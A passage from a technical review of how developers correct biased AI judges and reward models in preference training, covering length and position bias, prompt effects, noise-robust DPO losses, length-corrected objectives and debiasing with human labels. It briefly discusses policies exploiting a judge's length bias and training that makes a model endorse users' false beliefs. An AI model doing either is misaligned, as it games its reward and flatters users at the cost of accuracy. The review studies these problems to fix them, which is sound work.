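| None | 1,000 | 65% | 100 |
| Relabel the 100 wrong pairs | 1,000 | 55% | 0 |
| Drop the 100 wrong pairs | 900 | 61% | 0 |
| Reverse 100 of the longer answer's wins at random | 1,000 | 55% | about 169 |
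| Drop 222 of the longer answer's wins at random | 778 | 55% | about 66 |
| Drop 300 of the longer answer's wins at random | 700 | 50% | about 54 |

Dropping the mislabeled pairs leaves only correct labels, but the longer answer still wins too often because the shorter answer should have won the dropped pairs. Relabeling those pairs restores the missing wins, but it costs more because someone has to find the wrong labels among the 650. At the $0.67 per human label that Lee and colleagues estimated, checking all 650 would cost about $440.

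Reversing labels at random reaches the right win rate and makes the data worse, because about 85 of the 100 reversed labels were correct. Random dropping is gentler than the count of wrong labels suggests. If the developer keeps a share $k$ of the longer answer's wins and all of the shorter answer's, the odds that the longer answer wins a surviving pair are

$$\frac{k\,p}{1-p}$$

where $p$ is the chance that the judge picks the longer answer in that pair. Every pair's odds fall by the same factor, which amounts to subtracting a constant from the longer answer's reward. Here $k$ is 428/650, or 0.66, and the constant is 0.42. A pair that the longer answer wins 95% of the time still favors it 93% of the time after dropping, but only 80% of the time after random reversal. So if the bias is a fixed bonus for being longer, random dropping can remove it from a reward model even though it leaves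 wrong labels behind, and those labels then act as noise. (When pairs vary in quality, the bonus is somewhat larger than the two win rates suggest, and dropping 222 pairs removes only part of it.)

Balancing the dataset to 50% overcorrects in this example because it treats every link between length and winning as bias, when people do prefer the longer answer slightly more often. This may be why a reward model trained on balanced WebGPT data did barely better than chance in Singhal and colleagues' experiments. Length matching is stricter and keeps only pairs of similar length. It removes most of the direct evidence about length, good and bad, but it can also remove most of the data, and the reward model may still favor features that usually come with length.

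### Subtracting a fitted length effect

If the judge gives scores or probabilities, the developer can correct those instead of the verdicts. On the log-odds scale, the longer answer's 65% win rate is a lead of 0.62, and its 55% rate with human judges is a lead of 0.20. Subtracting the 0.42 difference from the longer answer's log-odds reverses only the verdicts in which it led by less than that. These are better verdicts to reverse than a random 100, because a bonus for length can change the winner only when the answers are close.

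A more careful version fits the correction on the human sample:

$$P(\text{a person prefers } y_1) = \sigma(\alpha\,\Delta s + \gamma\,\Delta T)$$

Here $\Delta s$ is the difference between the judge's scores for the two answers, $\Delta T$ is the difference in length, and $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ are fitted constants. A negative $\gamma$ means the judge favors longer answers more than people do. The fitted probabilities can serve as soft labels for all pairs, including those without a human label.

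Regressing the judge's scores on length alone and subtracting the result needs no human labels, but in the example it would remove the whole lead of 0.62, including the 0.20 that people share. A single $\gamma$ can also fail if the bias depends on the question. Extra detail may deserve credit in an answer about tax law and none in an answer to a yes-or-no question, so an average correction would be wrong for both.

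### Adding counterfactual pairs

A developer can also keep the existing labels and add pairs in which the worse answer has the favored feature. In the example, adding 182 pairs won by the shorter answer would bring the longer answer's win rate down to 55%. A small number of such pairs can have a large effect. Planted pairs making up less than 1% of the data were enough to make Zhang and colleagues' reward model favor bold type, and the same mechanism should work in reverse.

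The most useful pairs of answers differ in little besides the feature the labels are biased on, such as length. If the longer answer is also full of errors, a reward model can fit the label using the errors alone and learn nothing about length.

Zhou and colleagues trained judges on counterfactual pairs. GPT-4o wrote extra losing answers that contained subtle mistakes and displayed a biased feature, such as confident phrasing or attractive formatting. It then checked whether the original winner was still better, and this check removed 11.9% of the generated pairs. The table shows the effect on two kinds of judge built from Qwen2.5-7B, reward models and judges that write out their reasoning. Judges of each kind were trained by the same method with and without the added answers.

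| Judge | Accuracy, original pairs | Accuracy, edited pairs | Correct verdicts lost after edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning judge, ordinary pairs | 73.1% | 64.9% | 20.7% |
| Reasoning judge, with counterfactual pairs | 72.1% | 77.4% | 10.8% |
| Reward model, ordinary pairs | 74.3% | 58.4% | 30.4% |
| Reward model, with counterfactual pairs | 75.5% | 80.5% | 12.2% |

The share of lost verdicts fell by nearly half for the reasoning judge and by 60% for the reward model, but the middle column suggests that training may have reversed their bias. A judge that ignored the edited features would be about as accurate on the edited pairs as on the originals. All 18 untrained judges were less accurate on the edited pairs, while the judges trained on counterfactual pairs became 5 points more accurate on them. The trained judges have probably learned to count the features against an answer, which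 helps on a test where the worse answer always has them. A policy trained on their verdicts could then learn to avoid lists or confident statements even where these are useful. Putting the features in the better answer half the time would prevent the reversed bias if done in training and reveal it if done in testing.

Raising the proportion of counterfactual pairs from one for every four ordinary pairs to one for every one barely changed the reasoning judge's sensitivity to the edits (11.9% against 10.8%), but its agreement with the labels of one general benchmark fell from 60.7% to 53.2%. The method seems to suit small judges. In models from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, trained reward models had low sensitivity at every size, but smaller reasoning judges remained more sensitive than larger ones. Zhou and colleagues measured only the judges and did not train a policy on their labels.

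### Changing the prompt

An instruction is the cheapest remedy. Mukherjee and Sitaram told six judges to ignore length and position, and average accuracy on four benchmarks rose from 56.8% to 61.7%. Judging both orders without the instruction gave 60.0%. Taking a majority vote of five sampled verdicts gave only 58.1%, as one would expect if most of the errors are systematic. The effect of a new prompt is hard to predict, and Wei and colleagues therefore treat each combination of model and prompt as a separate judge. A developer who rewrites the prompt or rubric has to run the edit tests again. (Having the judge commit to its own answer first is also a change of prompt, but it addresses false acceptance.)

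Other text in the prompt can bias a judge. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, a sentence claiming that most people preferred the worse answer reversed 31% of Qwen2.5-7B's correct verdicts. A short phrase of hesitation between the two answers reversed 34%, in favor of the later answer.

Example verdicts, which developers include to show the judge what to do, can have a similar effect. Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, gave a Llama-3.1-8B judge four worked examples and had it accept or reject answers to questions about videos. The judge saw only text, including a reference answer. The answers stayed the same throughout, so only the examples could change the verdicts. These are the results for 200 answers from one dataset, of which people accepted 56.5%:

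| Examples marked "Yes" | Judge accepts | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 58.0% | 33 | 30 |
| 2 of 4 (first set) | 55.5% | 40 | 42 |
| 2 of 4 (second set) | 55.0% | 33 | 36 |
| 3 of 4 | 86.0% | 66 | 7 |

With three "Yes" examples out of four, the judge accepted 66 of the 87 wrong answers, about twice as many as with the other sets. On a second dataset, the same "Yes" examples raised its acceptance rate to 83.0%, compared with 63.5% for people. A skew toward "No" had no comparable effect on either dataset. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge already tends to accept answers, so a skew toward "No" first has to offset that tendency.

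The size of the effect is uncertain because only one set of examples was skewed toward "Yes", and that set also had a different mix of question types. In tests with a single example, "Yes" examples also produced more acceptances than "No" examples.

The effect on training depends on the reward. If the reward is the log-odds of "Yes" and the examples shift those log-odds by the same amount for every answer, the shift cancels within each group of answers. If the reward is the accept-or-reject verdict, the shift makes the judge reward wrong answers it would otherwise have rejected. Ahmad and colleagues did not train a policy. They recommend using balanced examples and averaging over several sets, which takes little extra work. But balance alone does not guarantee good verdicts, since the judge separated right from wrong answers no better with the first balanced set than with the skewed one.

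### Judges trained to resist bias

Training a judge takes far more resources than rewriting its prompt, but a developer who needs millions of verdicts only has to train it once. In *FairJudge*, Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained judges with 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters in three stages. The judges first learned from worked examples to apply a written rubric, then learned through DPO to prefer sound verdicts over biased ones, and finally learned through GRPO to give consistent results when scoring single answers and comparing pairs. The 8-billion-parameter judge matched the human labels in a test set 76.8% of the time, compared with 69.6% for its base model and 72.8% for the much larger Qwen2.5-72B.

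The evidence that FairJudge is less biased is weaker. Without the DPO stage, which was meant to remove bias, agreement on the human-labeled set fell by only about 1 point, to 75.7%. Verdicts on single answers and on pairs were consistent with each other 65.5% of the time, up from 60.6% for the base model. Yang and colleagues don't report how often verdicts change when an answer is lengthened or the answers are reordered. In the DPO stage, the favored verdicts came from a stronger judge and the others from the current judge or a weaker one, so part of the gain may come simply from learning from the stronger judge. The experiments measured only judges, not policies.

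Learning from a stronger judge can also introduce a bias. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, trained one copy of Mistral-7B as a judge on GPT-4's verdicts and written explanations, and another on GPT-3.5's. They tested both on pairs in which GPT-4 had deliberately written the worse answer. The judge taught by GPT-4 chose correctly 18.2% of the time, and the one taught by GPT-3.5 26.9%. On a second training set the figures were 25.3% and 31.4%. The gap remained when they trained only on examples where both teachers gave the same verdict, so the explanations must pass on some of the preference for GPT-4's writing. But most of the errors have another cause, which is that the worse answers were written to look better than they were. Even the judge taught by GPT-3.5 was wrong on about 70% of these pairs.

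Their remedy brings in a cheaper assistant model that doesn't share the teacher's taste:

1. The assistant labels the same pairs, and a DPO model learns from the labels on which assistant and teacher agree. The developer then discards pairs where this model's implicit reward doesn't clearly favor the labeled winner.
2. The assistant lists serious flaws in both answers and rewrites the teacher's explanation to take account of them.
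3. The small judge trains on the remaining labels and the revised explanations.

Liu and colleagues report that this filter reduces the bias while maintaining accuracy on six benchmarks. Like dropping inconsistent pairs, it has the drawback of removing close comparisons. It also can't detect a bias that the assistant and the teacher share, such as a preference for long answers. Like the earlier tests, these covered only the judges, not the language models they train.

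### Reading a verdict from inside the judge

A judge's activations can also contain better information than its verdict reflects. Mukherjee and Sitaram tested this on the adversarial part of LLMBar, where their 50 judges' verdicts, averaged over both orders, were right only 45.6% of the time. The researchers then computed the verdict each layer would give if it were the last, and used human labels to train a small classifier, called a probe, on these values. The probe was right 75.8% of the time, and a version that used more of the information in the activations was right 84.6%.

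Always choosing the shorter answer would have been right 79.9% of the time on this benchmark, so a probe could do well by learning that rule. When the researchers removed the influence of length and eight other surface features, the fuller probe was still right 68.6% of the time, compared with 50.7% with shuffled labels. The judges' activations therefore contain information about quality that their verdicts lack.

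The method needs access to the judge's internals and a few hundred human labels from the same kind of data, because a probe fitted on one benchmark did badly on another. With 256 labels, probes averaged 68.2%, compared with 61.7% for instructing the judge to ignore length and position, but all the advantage came from the two benchmarks where length strongly predicts the right answer. In a separate comparison, fine-tuning the judge on the same number of labels gave 72.4%, compared with 63.4% for the probe. Deleting the judge's internal representation of length removed its length bias but did not improve its agreement with people.

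Unlike the studies of trained judges, this one also trained policies on the corrected labels. The policies had 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, fewer than the judges' 7 and 9 billion. After DPO on LLMBar pairs, the smaller policy was tested on only 80 held-out pairs. It ranked 46.3% of them correctly when trained on the judge's verdicts, 78.7% when trained on the probe's labels and 82.5% when trained on human labels. On RewardBench 2, the probe's labels gained 1 to 3 points over the verdicts.

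These scores measure how the policies rank answers they are given, not what they write. A policy that only learned to prefer short answers would also score about 80% on the LLMBar pairs, so the large gain could come from the new labels reversing a length bias.

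## Correcting a known bias in the training objective, and choosing where to correct

A developer can also leave a judge's labels unchanged and change the loss that the policy trains on. Each such correction assumes something about which labels are wrong, and helps only if the judge's errors roughly fit that assumption.

### Random flips

Suppose chance reverses a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the labels, and the developer knows $\varepsilon$. Let $L(w,l)$ be the DPO loss for a pair as labeled, and $L(l,w)$ the loss with winner and loser exchanged. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) removes the effect of the flips on average by training on

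$$L_{\mathrm{robust}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L(w,l) - \varepsilon\,L(l,w)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

If the policy's implied reward is higher by 1 for the better answer, the ordinary loss is 0.313 when the label is right and 1.313 when it is reversed. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.2, the corrected losses are −0.02 and 1.65. Four labels in five are right, so the corrected loss averages 0.313, the same as the ordinary loss with clean labels.

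The value is negative because the corrected loss for a single label has no lower limit. Here it keeps falling by about a third for each unit that the implied reward gap widens. Contrary labels on similar pairs have to keep the gap from growing, and they can't if the policy memorizes each pair separately. Overestimating $\varepsilon$ can also make the gap grow without limit. If the developer sets it to 0.3, the best learned gap is infinite for any answer that wins more than 70% of its recorded comparisons.

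Even with the right $\varepsilon$, robust DPO offers little gain. It only stretches the learned gap from 0.57 back to 1, much as a lower $\beta$ would, and doesn't reduce the number of labels needed for close pairs. In Liang and colleagues' tests with 40% flips, robust DPO's win rate was 0.5 to 10.8 points higher than plain DPO's across all six combinations of model and dataset, but it did worse in all six without added flips.

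An older variant, conservative DPO, adds the reversed loss instead of subtracting it. *Inducing Robustness in a 2 Dimensional Direct Preference Optimization Paradigm* (2025) derives it as a bound on the loss for noisy labels. Adding the reversed loss guards against memorization, because no single label can push the gap beyond 1.39 when $\varepsilon$ is 0.2. But the noise has already shrunk the gap to 0.57, and conservative DPO shrinks it further, to 0.34, instead of restoring it.

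Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, do without a known flip rate. Let $z$ be the policy's implied reward gap in favor of the labeled winner. A loss $\ell$ is symmetric if $\ell(z) + \ell(-z)$ is always the same constant $K$. Its average under random flips is then

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(z) + \varepsilon\,\ell(-z) = (1-2\varepsilon)\,\ell(z) + \varepsilon K$$

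For losses such as the sigmoid loss, $1/(1+e^{z})$, flips with $\varepsilon$ below one half only rescale the loss and add a constant, so they don't change which policy minimizes it. The sigmoid loss also gives little weight to labels that strongly contradict the policy. A label that goes against an implied gap of 3 gets a weight of 0.05, compared with 0.95 under DPO.

However, a symmetric loss preserves only the ranking. It pushes the policy toward the largest possible gap whether an answer deserves to win 55% or 95% of the time, so the policy no longer learns how much better the answer is.

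ROPO, Liang and colleagues' method, keeps a little of the DPO loss for this reason:

$$L_{\mathrm{ROPO}} = \frac{4\alpha}{(1+\alpha)^2}\,L_{\mathrm{DPO}} + \frac{4\alpha^2}{(1+\alpha)^2}\,L_{\mathrm{sigmoid}}$$

ROPO sets $\alpha = 14$, which gives weights of 0.25 and 3.48. It also drops the 20% of pairs with the highest loss, samples new answers to their prompts, and adds pairs in which an original answer is preferred to a new one.

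Nishimori and colleagues compared the losses on their own, without ROPO's filtering and resampling. They trained Llama-3.2-3B on 20,000 UltraFeedback pairs and had GPT-4o-mini compare its answers with reference answers. The win rates in percent, averaged over ten rounds of sampling, were these:

| Loss | No added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 60.3 | 58.3 | 55.5 |
| Robust DPO, given the true flip rate | 60.4 | 58.1 | 55.2 |
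| ROPO's loss | 62.9 | 62.9 | 58.4 |
| Sigmoid loss | 63.3 | 63.5 | 60.7 |

The sigmoid loss lost 2.6 points between the first and last columns, and DPO lost 4.8. But the sigmoid loss was already 3 points ahead without added flips, so more than half of its final lead may be unrelated to the added noise. That early lead may come from errors in the original labels, or the loss may train this model better for other reasons.

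Most of ROPO's tolerance also comes from its loss. On UltraFeedback with 40% of the preference labels flipped, Liang and colleagues' Mistral-7B policy had a win rate of 82.7% with DPO, 86.3% with ROPO's loss and 88.1% with filtering added. Adding resampling lowered it to 87.7%. In these figures the loss contributes about twice as much as filtering, although Liang and colleagues call filtering the most effective part.

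### Why a length bias survives all of these losses

These losses assume that fewer than half the labels are wrong for every kind of pair the policy can recognize. A judge that adds 0.5 to the reward for every 100 tokens breaks this assumption. In the earlier example, where the better answer leads by 0.8 in quality but is 200 tokens shorter, the bias acts like a flip rate of 63%. The factor $1-2\varepsilon$ is then −0.26, so a symmetric loss is lowest when the policy prefers the longer, worse answer.

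Robust DPO makes the problem slightly worse. The judge's labels put the better answer behind by 0.2, and the correction, with $\varepsilon$ set to 0.2, widens that gap to 0.34. Dr. DPO shows the same problem in Cho and colleagues' tests, where its accuracy fell below chance.

Nishimori and colleagues say their method also handles errors that favor one side, such as those of an annotator who prefers GPT-4's answers to GPT-3's. Their proof allows the error rate to depend on which answer comes first. This covers position bias when the order is random, but it doesn't cover their own example if GPT-4's answer always comes first. Suppose the annotator records every GPT-4 win correctly but records 40% of GPT-3's wins as losses. GPT-4's answer then wins most recorded comparisons even if it deserves to win only 17%. The paper acknowledges that the method assumes errors are unrelated to the particular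 pair, which excludes this case.

### Taking length out of DPO

The best-known corrections for length date from 2024. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) charges the policy $\alpha$ for every token. When the reward in the KL-penalized objective becomes $r(x,y) - \alpha\,|y|$, where $|y|$ is the answer's length, the usual DPO derivation gives the loss

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} + \alpha\,\big(|y_w| - |y_l|\big)\right)$$

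The last term accounts for the part of each verdict that comes from length, so the policy is trained to fit only the rest. If the judge's length bonus is 0.5 per 100 tokens, an $\alpha$ of 0.005 removes it exactly.

*SimPO* (2024) replaces the implied reward with one based on the average log-probability per token:

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\beta}{|y|} \log \pi(y \mid x)$$

Without the division, a long answer scores low merely because every token lowers its total log-probability, and training has to inflate the probabilities of long winners to make up for it. The full loss, which *MDPO* (2025) sets out, also requires the winner to lead by a margin $\gamma$:

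$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) - \gamma\big)$$

SamPO, from Lu and colleagues, evens out the number of tokens in DPO's two sums. If $T_m$ is the length of the shorter answer, the margin becomes

$$\Delta = \beta \sum_{t \in S_w} \log \frac{\pi(y_w^t \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w^t \mid x)} - \beta \sum_{t \in S_l} \log \frac{\pi(y_l^t \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l^t \mid x)}$$

where $S_w$ and $S_l$ are random samples of $T_m$ token positions, and each token's probability also depends on the tokens before it.

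Lu and colleagues tested all three on UltraFeedback, whose labels come from GPT-4, a much stronger model than the policies. The win rates are from AlpacaEval 2 and are corrected for length. The last figure in each group is the average score on five benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and instruction following.

| Loss | Tülu 2 13B: tokens | Win rate | Benchmarks | Llama-3-8B: tokens | Win rate | Benchmarks |
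|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 262 | 10.0% | 49.7 | 421 | 22.9% | 61.1 |
| DPO | 372 | 15.0% | 52.8 | 422 | 23.2% | 62.8 |
| DPO with length penalty | 250 | 13.4% | 52.6 | 377 | 27.4% | 61.8 |
| SimPO | 336 | 7.8% | 50.5 | 375 | 31.3% | 64.1 |
| SamPO | 339 | 17.6% | 53.0 | 375 | 32.0% | 64.2 |

The length penalty stopped Tülu's answers from growing longer but slightly lowered its win rate. On Llama, it shortened the answers and raised the win rate. SimPO nearly matched the best result on Llama, but GPT-4 judged Tülu to be worse after SimPO training than before. Lu and colleagues kept almost all settings the same across losses, which is fair in one sense but puts a loss that needs different settings at a disadvantage. SamPO, their own method, had the highest win rate with both models, though Tülu's answers still grew longer.

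Shorter answers aren't always better. On Anthropic's dialogue data, Pythia-2.8B's answers averaged 250 tokens after DPO, 113 after SamPO and only 15 after SimPO. In one example from Lu and colleagues, the preferred answer was "I'll give you the links" and the SimPO-trained model wrote only "Sure!". GPT-4 still chose SimPO's answers over the starting model's 79% of the time, compared with 74% for DPO and 83% for SamPO. On summaries, SimPO's win rate was 33%, and some of its output was ungrammatical. SamPO's summaries were longer than DPO's (70 tokens against 54) and won more often (66% against 61%). Each win rate comes from 256 prompts, so a difference of a few points could be due to chance.

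In another test of SamPO, Lu and colleagues trained a 72-billion-parameter model on about 480,000 pairs and had human annotators judge whether its answers to reading, reasoning and role-play prompts were acceptable. On average, 78.2% were acceptable with SamPO, compared with 72.0% with DPO and 70.0% before preference training. These human ratings are better evidence of quality than GPT-4's verdicts, although the paper doesn't report how long these models' answers were.

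None of the three losses makes the labels neutral, and SamPO and SimPO aren't designed to. Suppose a 300-token winner is paired with a 100-token loser. SamPO always includes the token that ends the loser but includes the one that ends the winner only a third of the time, so training still makes the policy less likely to stop. In the simple model of DPO's first steps, with a 1 in 200 chance of stopping at each token, SamPO removes only a third of this pair's push toward longer answers.

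### Reward models that separate length from quality

When a reward model stands between the labels and the policy, the correction can go there. *ODIN* (2024) gives the reward model two outputs, one for quality and one for length. Together they have to explain the verdicts:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(\Delta r_{\mathrm{quality}} + \Delta r_{\mathrm{length}}\big)$$

Additional loss terms push the length signal into the length output and out of the quality output. The developer then discards the length output and trains the policy on the quality output.

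ODIN measures the link with length by a linear correlation. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, allow any curve. They first train an ordinary reward model and let it become biased. A small network then learns to predict the reward from length alone, by making its prediction $\hat r(|y|)$ correlate as strongly as possible with the actual reward. After that, the two models take turns, eight steps at a time, and the reward model trains on

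$$L = L_{\mathrm{BT}} + \big|\rho\big(r(x,y),\, \hat r(|y|)\big)\big|$$

where $L_{\mathrm{BT}}$ is the usual Bradley-Terry loss and $\rho$ is the correlation. The fitted curve rose almost in a straight line up to about 100 tokens and then flattened, so a constant charge per token would have overcorrected among long answers.

They trained reward models on 30,000 human-labeled pairs from Anthropic's dialogue data. They then had each reward model relabel 8,000 further pairs and trained a policy on those pairs with DPO. The policy and the reward model both came from Qwen2.5-7B, so the judge was not smaller than the policy. GPT-4 compared the finished policy's answers with those of the policy before DPO.

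| Reward model | Accuracy, longer answer won | Accuracy, shorter answer won | Policy's tokens | Win rate, corrected for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.7% | 56.9% | 254 | 58.6% |
| Constant charge per token | 79.8% | 59.0% | 227 | 57.7% |
| ODIN | 78.6% | 59.5% | 244 | 58.9% |
| Fitted curve | 73.6% | 65.7% | 174 | 62.2% |

Similar accuracy in the first two columns doesn't prove that a model is unbiased. But humans preferred the longer answer in 58% of the test pairs, so we can work out how often each model chose the longer one. The ordinary reward model did so in about 65% of pairs, ODIN in 63% and the fitted version in 57%, close to the human rate. With Gemma2-9B, the ordinary model chose the longer answer in 69% of pairs and the fitted version in 54%, a little below the human rate.

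Zhao and colleagues acknowledge a risk in that last figure. People often prefer detailed answers, and some prompts ask for them, so a method that drives the correlation with length to zero removes this preference along with the bias.

### Agreement with the user

For sycophancy, Shapira and colleagues' untested penalty is the smallest one that keeps training from making the behavior more common. For a behavior that an answer either shows or doesn't, their covariance formula gives its size for each prompt:

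$$\lambda = \max\!\left(0,\; \beta \log \frac{m_1}{m_0}\right)$$

As before, $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the averages of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the starting policy's answers with and without the behavior. Subtracting $\lambda$ from the reward of every answer that endorses the user's false belief divides the odds of endorsement by $m_1/m_0$, the factor by which training would otherwise have multiplied them. The resulting policy is the closest one to the policy that training would otherwise produce, among those that endorse false beliefs no more often than the starting policy.

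If endorsing answers get a flat bonus of 0.3, the penalty is 0.3. The formula is more useful when a few answers have very high scores. In the earlier case where 5% of endorsing answers scored far above the rest, comparing averages would give a penalty of zero, but the formula gives 0.41 with $\beta$ at 0.2.

The penalty holds sycophancy at its starting rate but doesn't reduce it further. It also requires a detector that can distinguish agreement with a false belief from agreement with a true one, and a small judge may do this poorly. A detector that flags all agreement would teach the policy to contradict users who are right.

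### When the developer doesn't know the bias

The corrections so far assume either that the errors are random flips or that the developer can name the feature behind them. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, assume neither, but they do need people to label some of the pairs. The judge labels these pairs too, and the difference between its verdicts and the human ones serves as an estimate of the bias in the loss. Debiased DPO (DDPO) subtracts that estimate:

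$$\hat L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{judge only}} \ell(\hat z_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{both}} w_i\,\big[\ell(\hat z_i) - \ell(z_i)\big]$$

Here $\hat z_i$ is the judge's label for a pair, $z_i$ is the human label, and $\ell$ is the DPO loss for a given label. $N$ pairs have only the judge's label and $n$ have both. The weight $w_i$ is the probability of the two answers under the model that wrote the judge-labeled data, divided by their probability under the model that wrote the human-labeled data. It equals 1 when the same model wrote both.

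The bracket is zero whenever the judge and the person agree. When they disagree, it equals the policy's implied reward gap in favor of the person's choice. The correction therefore pushes the policy steadily toward the person's choice on each disputed pair. Like robust DPO's loss, it can fall without limit if the policy memorizes those few pairs.

Xia and colleagues prove a bound on how far the trained policy's reward falls short of the best achievable. Apart from constants, it is

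$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\sqrt{\frac{v}{N}} + \sqrt{\frac{v\,\nu}{n}} + \sqrt{\nu}\;\|\hat w - w\|\right)$$

where $v$ measures how flexible the policy is, $\nu$ is how often the judge disagrees with people, and $\|\hat w - w\|$ is the error in the estimated weights. The proof assumes that the human reward is one the policy can represent, that the weights stay within bounds and that $v$ is finite. If the judge disagrees on 10% of pairs, 1,000 human labels count in the middle term like 10,000.

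A good judge is therefore valuable, but correcting a bad one can give a less precise estimate than using the human labels alone. The simplest use of the idea is to estimate how often people prefer the longer of two answers. If the true rate is 55%, 200 human labels alone give a margin of error of about 7 points. If the judge has a net bias of 10 points, using those labels to correct its rate on the full data gives a margin of about 4 points when it disagrees with people on 10% of pairs, and about 9 points when it disagrees on 40%. The two methods are equally precise at a disagreement rate of about one quarter, and the same threshold applies to the noise in DPO's gradient at the start of training.

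Most of Xia and colleagues' experiments are on the wrong side of that line. They flipped 40% of the labels at random, restored the true labels on a fifth of the pairs, and trained policies with 125 million and 1.5 billion parameters. In the last row of the table, Qwen3-1.7B labeled the pairs instead, and a much larger Qwen3 model took the place of people. These are win rates, against the starting policy for movie reviews and reference answers for the other tasks:

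| Task and source of errors | DPO on mixed labels | DDPO | DPO on all true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews, random flips | 83.9% | 93.3% | 96.1% |
| Summaries, random flips | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% |
| Dialogue, random flips | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
| Dialogue, Qwen3-1.7B as judge | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% |

DDPO closed 77% to 92% of the gap to true labels when labels were flipped at random, and 60% with the real judge. The 60% result matters most, because random flips aren't the kind of bias the method is meant to correct. That judge was slightly larger than the 1.5-billion-parameter policy and agreed with the large model on 62% of pairs. The large model also scored the finished policies, so its scores weren't an independent check.

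The experiments don't compare DDPO with a policy trained only on the fifth of pairs with true labels, which is the comparison a developer would most want. With disagreement near 40%, such a policy might have done as well. The human-labeled pairs also came from the same pool as the rest, so every $w_i$ was 1 and the experiments did not test the reweighting.

### DIPO, the online version

The same paper offers a companion method, debiased identity preference optimization (DIPO), for developers who doubt that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry formula. It gives answers no rewards. Instead, it maximizes the probability that people would prefer the policy's answer to the reference model's, minus a KL penalty. The judge estimates that probability on fresh answers, and human-labeled pairs again supply a correction:

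$$\widehat{\mathrm{Bias}} = \frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (\hat z_i - z_i)\,(u_i - u_i')$$

In this formula, $\hat z_i$ and $z_i$ are 1 if the first answer wins and 0 otherwise. The weight $u_i$ is the probability that the current policy writes the first answer and the reference model writes the second, divided by the probability that the model that generated the answers in the human data writes both. The weight $u_i'$ is the same ratio with the two answers swapped.

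These weights change as the policy learns, and they can become very large for long answers. If the policy makes each token of a 200-token answer 1% more probable than the model that wrote it did, the ratio of the two models' probabilities for the whole answer is about 7. At 5% per token, the ratio is about 17,000, and a single disputed pair could dominate the estimate. Xia and colleagues therefore clip the weights, which reintroduces some bias when the clipping takes effect. In their dialogue test of DIPO, they limited answers to 32 tokens.

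DIPO has stronger theoretical guarantees than DDPO. Errors in the judge's preferences and errors in the estimated source of the human data enter the main guarantee only as a product, so a small error in one can offset a larger error in the other. When judge labels far outnumber human labels, the estimate is also as precise as any regular method can make it. However, these results assume that the judge's error shrinks toward zero as the data grow, which isn't true of a judge with a persistent bias toward long answers.

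The results are mixed. On summaries with randomly flipped labels, the win rate was 66.2% without the correction, 71.7% with DIPO and 77.6% with a variant that gives the human labels extra weight. But an existing offline version of the same objective, with no bias correction, reached 73.1%. When Qwen3-30B, a judge far larger than the policy, supplied the labels, DIPO had a higher win rate than the offline version at a low sampling temperature (79.0% against 76.7%) and a lower one at a high temperature (67.8% against 74.6%).

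### One wordy judge, corrected in two places

The judge described earlier picks the longer answer in 650 of 1,000 pairs where people would do so in 550. If the bias is a fixed bonus, it adds 0.42 to the judge's log-odds of picking the longer answer. If the two answers in every pair also differ by 100 tokens, a developer can either subtract 0.42 from those log-odds and train on the corrected soft labels, or keep the original labels and use the length penalty with an $\alpha$ of 0.0042 per token. With enough data, both methods lead to the same policy.

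The label correction and the penalty also have nearly the same effect on DPO's first steps. The judge's winners are on average 30 tokens longer than its losers, and the label correction reduces this gap to 10 tokens. In the simple length model, that removes two thirds of the push toward longer answers. The penalty removes slightly more because it gives less weight to pairs that the longer answer won. The remaining push reflects the human preference for length, but DPO may enlarge it by summing over tokens. Correcting the labels can't change that sum, so a developer can combine corrected labels with SamPO or raise $\alpha$ further.

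The practical differences are larger. Anyone can count the corrected labels before training and see that the longer answer now wins 55% of the time. The same labels also work for DPO, a reward model or any later method. The effect of a penalty is visible only after training a policy. However, a penalty works with plain winner-loser labels, and trying another value of $\alpha$ requires a new training run but no new verdicts.

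Both versions go wrong if the bonus varies between kinds of prompt. Suppose 30% of the prompts are about tax law, where people and the judge both prefer the longer answer 75% of the time. All the bias then comes from the other prompts, where the judge favors the longer answer 61% of the time and people 46%. Subtracting 0.42 on every prompt lowers the tax-law rate to 66%, which penalizes useful detail, and lowers the rate on the others only to 50%. Fitting a separate correction for each kind of prompt solves this, but the developer has to know which kinds matter and have enough human labels for each. DDPO doesn't need the categories, but it still needs enough disputed pairs of each kind.

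### Choosing a correction

The choice depends mainly on the error, and then on what the developer has to work with:

| Error | What the developer has | Reasonable first choice |
|---|---|---|
| Random flips | Any labels | More labels or a symmetric loss; robust DPO only if the flip rate is known |
| Length | The judge's probabilities and a few hundred human labels | Correct the labels, by kind of prompt if possible |
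| Length | Winner-loser labels only | Length penalty, with $\alpha$ fitted to a human sample |
| Answers grow although winners and losers are equally long | DPO training | SamPO or another loss that evens out length |
| Agreement with false beliefs | Scores and a reliable detector | Shapira and colleagues' penalty, as an experiment |
| Unknown bias, judge disagrees with people on under a quarter of pairs | Thousands of human labels on similar pairs | DDPO |
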